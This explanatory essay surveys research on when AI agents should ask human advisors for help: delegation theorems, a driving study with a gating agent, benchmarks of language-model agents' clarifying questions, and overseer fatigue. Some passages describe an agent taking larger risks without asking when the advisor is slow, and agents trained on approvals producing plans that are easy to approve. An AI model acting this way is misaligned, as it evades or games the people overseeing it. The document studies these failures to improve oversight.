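In robotics, a common trigger for calling the human is the agent's uncertainty about what to do next. Xue, An and Yan show in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that this trigger can miss danger. In a driving simulator, a car was pointing the wrong way, but the trigger was unlikely to call the human. After a few visits to a dangerous area, the agent may no longer be uncertain there. A second trigger, which imitated people's decisions to intervene, called the human at a safe moment, probably because people are overly cautious near hazards.

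Xue and colleagues instead train a separate gating agent to decide when to hand control to the person. After each handover, the person drives for a few steps, reports whether the handover was warranted, and says whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one. The gating agent uses these answers to estimate the long-term value of handing over. The driving agent receives −1 for the action just before a handover and 0 for its other actions. It doesn't copy the person, who may drive badly.

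The participants were students who knew little or nothing about the simulator, and the experimenters added random delays to the controls. With the gating agent, the students were involved in 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps, whereas two methods that rely on constant watching involved a human in all 20,000. The gating agent also had the fewest dangerous events during training of any method with a human in the loop, 51 compared with 55 to 74 for the others.

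The trained agent then drove alone on new roads. It succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 19% for the next best method. It had more accidents and road departures per run (5.8 compared with 3.9), but it also earned more reward per run, so the two methods were about equally dangerous per unit of reward.

Xue and colleagues prove that the person and the agent together earn at least as much reward as the better of the two would alone, minus 2ε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest error in the learned reward and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so the bound is useless unless ε is below 0.005. The bound also doesn't limit losses during training, so it isn't a regret bound.

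### How should the request rate fall?

The number of requests can be sublinear in the horizon without the rate of requests falling during a run. The agent of Plaut and colleagues makes random queries at the same rate throughout, and only its queries about unfamiliar states become less frequent. Kosoy's agent stops asking when its remaining hypotheses no longer conflict over what is safe, and in Ebtekar and Cohen's design the rate of random handovers falls over time. If new kinds of situation keep turning up, elapsed time alone is a poor guide to how often to ask. An agent with a distance trigger will ask more often again when they appear.

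The designer must also choose a horizon in advance. Plaut and colleagues suggest a standard workaround: restart the algorithm with double the horizon whenever the planned one runs out. This works for sublinear regret, but the total risk of catastrophe cannot go to zero because the risk from the first phase remains.

Suppose the risk over T steps is T^(−1/4), the one-dimensional rate without constants. A first phase of a million steps then has a risk of 3.2%. If each later phase is twice as long as the one before, it adds 84% as much risk, so the total approaches 20%. If the first phase is ten billion steps long, the total approaches 2%.

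Planning for the longest plausible run from the start is therefore safer, but this requires a stricter standard of familiarity. On a line of length 1, the agent may have to ask about 100,000 unfamiliar states for each action instead of 1,000.

### What if the advisor is absent?

Most of the theorems assume that the advisor answers at once. If the advisor in the break-even example is available on only one step in five, at random, the agent waits four steps on average. If it loses 1 unit of reward on each of those steps, asking reduces its reward by 4.07 units instead of 0.07, and the break-even risk rises to about 8 in 10,000, nearly 60 times as high. A reward-maximising agent therefore has reason to take larger risks without asking when the advisor is slow.

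The pressure is weaker if the agent has something useful to do while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one intermittently available person. While a question is waiting, an agent can work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, or search its records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer there. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask earlier, because the answer can arrive while it works.

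Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then succeeds with probability 30%. After three failures, the next search has only an 8% chance of succeeding.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no policy that scores each task separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the minimum and 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. Their model has no traps, and the person's answers are always correct.

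When waiting is itself dangerous, the agent needs a fallback that the designer has checked beforehand, such as pulling over to the side of the road. Without one, the agent has to guess, as in Kosoy's two-state example.

### Do trained agents ask at the right moments?

Language-model agents also ask people for help, although they don't use any of these algorithms. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five essential facts from each or made them unclear. The agent can recover a fact only by asking a question that targets it. The score for asking penalises both too few and too many questions, so an agent that finds four of five gaps but asks 50 questions scores only about 15%.

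With three attempts at each database task, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% with full information but 39% when it had to ask for the missing facts. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. Newer models do much better on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4.

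Training can improve this skill directly. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks it hadn't seen in training. Training on database tasks also improved its programming, and training on programming improved its work on database tasks.

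If we count only the rewards for single questions, asking increases the expected reward when a question has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap. That threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would waste a minute or destroy a database, so this training doesn't teach a model to ask more readily when more is at stake.

Instructions help some agents far more than others. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of tasks with its default settings and 53% with stern instructions that it must ask. The best instructions raised Claude Code's success rate only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a ban on inferring missing answers from existing code.

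The agent may ask poor questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases (23% and 12%). Of 609 questions from all the models, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 24% were about one the user had left out.

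Even when agents on the information tasks asked about the omitted requirement, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% for the same requirements when they worked from the original request. In the delegation theorems, the advisor's action takes effect directly, but a language-model agent still has to use the answer correctly, and no query bound accounts for its failure to do so.

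A separate rule for deciding when to ask may work better than the model's own judgement. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) tests learned rules on medical questioning, household planning, mathematics and database queries. The rules limited missed requests and made substantially fewer unnecessary ones than models that decided for themselves when to ask.

Anthropic found that, in everyday use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and stopped to ask more often than its users interrupted it. This suggests that Claude Code has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions may not come at the right moments.

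### When the detector of unfamiliar states errs

Agents often have to judge whether a situation is unfamiliar without having practised doing so. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for agents that train without any contact with the expert and must then decide when to hand over control in environments that differ from those they trained in.

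Plaut and colleagues assume exact distances between states, but their proof still works if the error is limited. If the measured distance is always between half and twice the true one, a state that passes as familiar lies within 2ε of a recorded one, so the limit on the harm from each wrong prediction doubles. Recorded states with the same answer may also be only ε/2 apart, so up to 2^n times as many queries can fit into an n-dimensional space, which is twice as many in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in ten.

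The guarantee fails if the detector sometimes mistakes a completely different state for a familiar one. False alarms are less serious because they break the limit on queries but not the limit on risk. Kosoy's theorem is unaffected because its agent doesn't measure distances.

### When the overseer loses skill and attention

If an agent asks for help less and less often, its advisor gets less practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They review evidence that people who face a stream of approval requests stop reading them closely. Experienced developers also tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Training an agent on such approvals may teach it to produce plans that are easy to approve.

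Much of this evidence comes from self-reports and from studies of chatbots or older kinds of automation, so the size of the effect on people who oversee agents is uncertain. But even a small effect can mean that a theorem that assumes a fixed advisor no longer applies.

Kosoy's guarantee is the most sensitive to advisor mistakes. Suppose button a breaks the fragile machine only half the time and otherwise gives a reward of 1. If a tired advisor presses it by mistake and the machine survives, the agent rules out the hypothesis that the machine is fragile, because under that hypothesis the advisor would never press a. The agent then presses a itself until the machine breaks. Adding a small chance of slips to every hypothesis doesn't help, because every action would then pass the agent's check and the agent would never delegate.

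The bound of Plaut and colleagues holds even if the advisor is unsafe, but not if tiredness makes the advisor inconsistent. The bound of Radanovic and colleagues holds in episodic tasks when the human's behavior drifts slowly. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee does not require an advisor, so it holds however much skill the human loses.

The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose include breaks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that test whether the overseer is still paying attention. Planted errors can reveal a decline, but they can't show that an advisor is nearly perfect. If the advisor catches 300 in a row, the designer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1%. Showing that they miss fewer than 1.4 in 100,000, the threshold in the break-even example, would again take about 214,000 planted errors, all of them caught.

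The agent can also give the advisor some practice by sending queries it doesn't need. It shows the advisor a state, records the answer and then takes its own action, so a poor answer doesn't reduce the reward. If the fee is 0.01 per query, practice on 1% of steps uses up 1 unit of reward per 10,000 steps. The number of queries then grows linearly with the horizon, which the theorems are meant to avoid, but this may be worthwhile if it keeps the advisor competent for when the agent needs help.
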